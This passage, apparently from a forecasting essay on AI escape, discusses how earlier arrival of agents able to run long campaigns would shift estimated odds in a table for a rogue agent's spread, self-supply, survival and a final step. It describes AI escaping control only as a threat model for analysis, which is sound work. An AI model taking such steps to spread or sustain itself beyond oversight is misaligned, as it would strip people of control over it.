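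The time-horizon dates affect the middle rows of the table. If agents able to run long campaigns arrive in 2028 instead of 2030, many people will have two more years to try, and some will improve on earlier failures, which would raise the figures for spread, self-supply and survival. The figure for the last step would fall, because the general systems inside AI companies would be improving too. Someone who comes to expect faster progress could therefore become more worried that some AI will escape, but less confident that a hacking agent will be the first.
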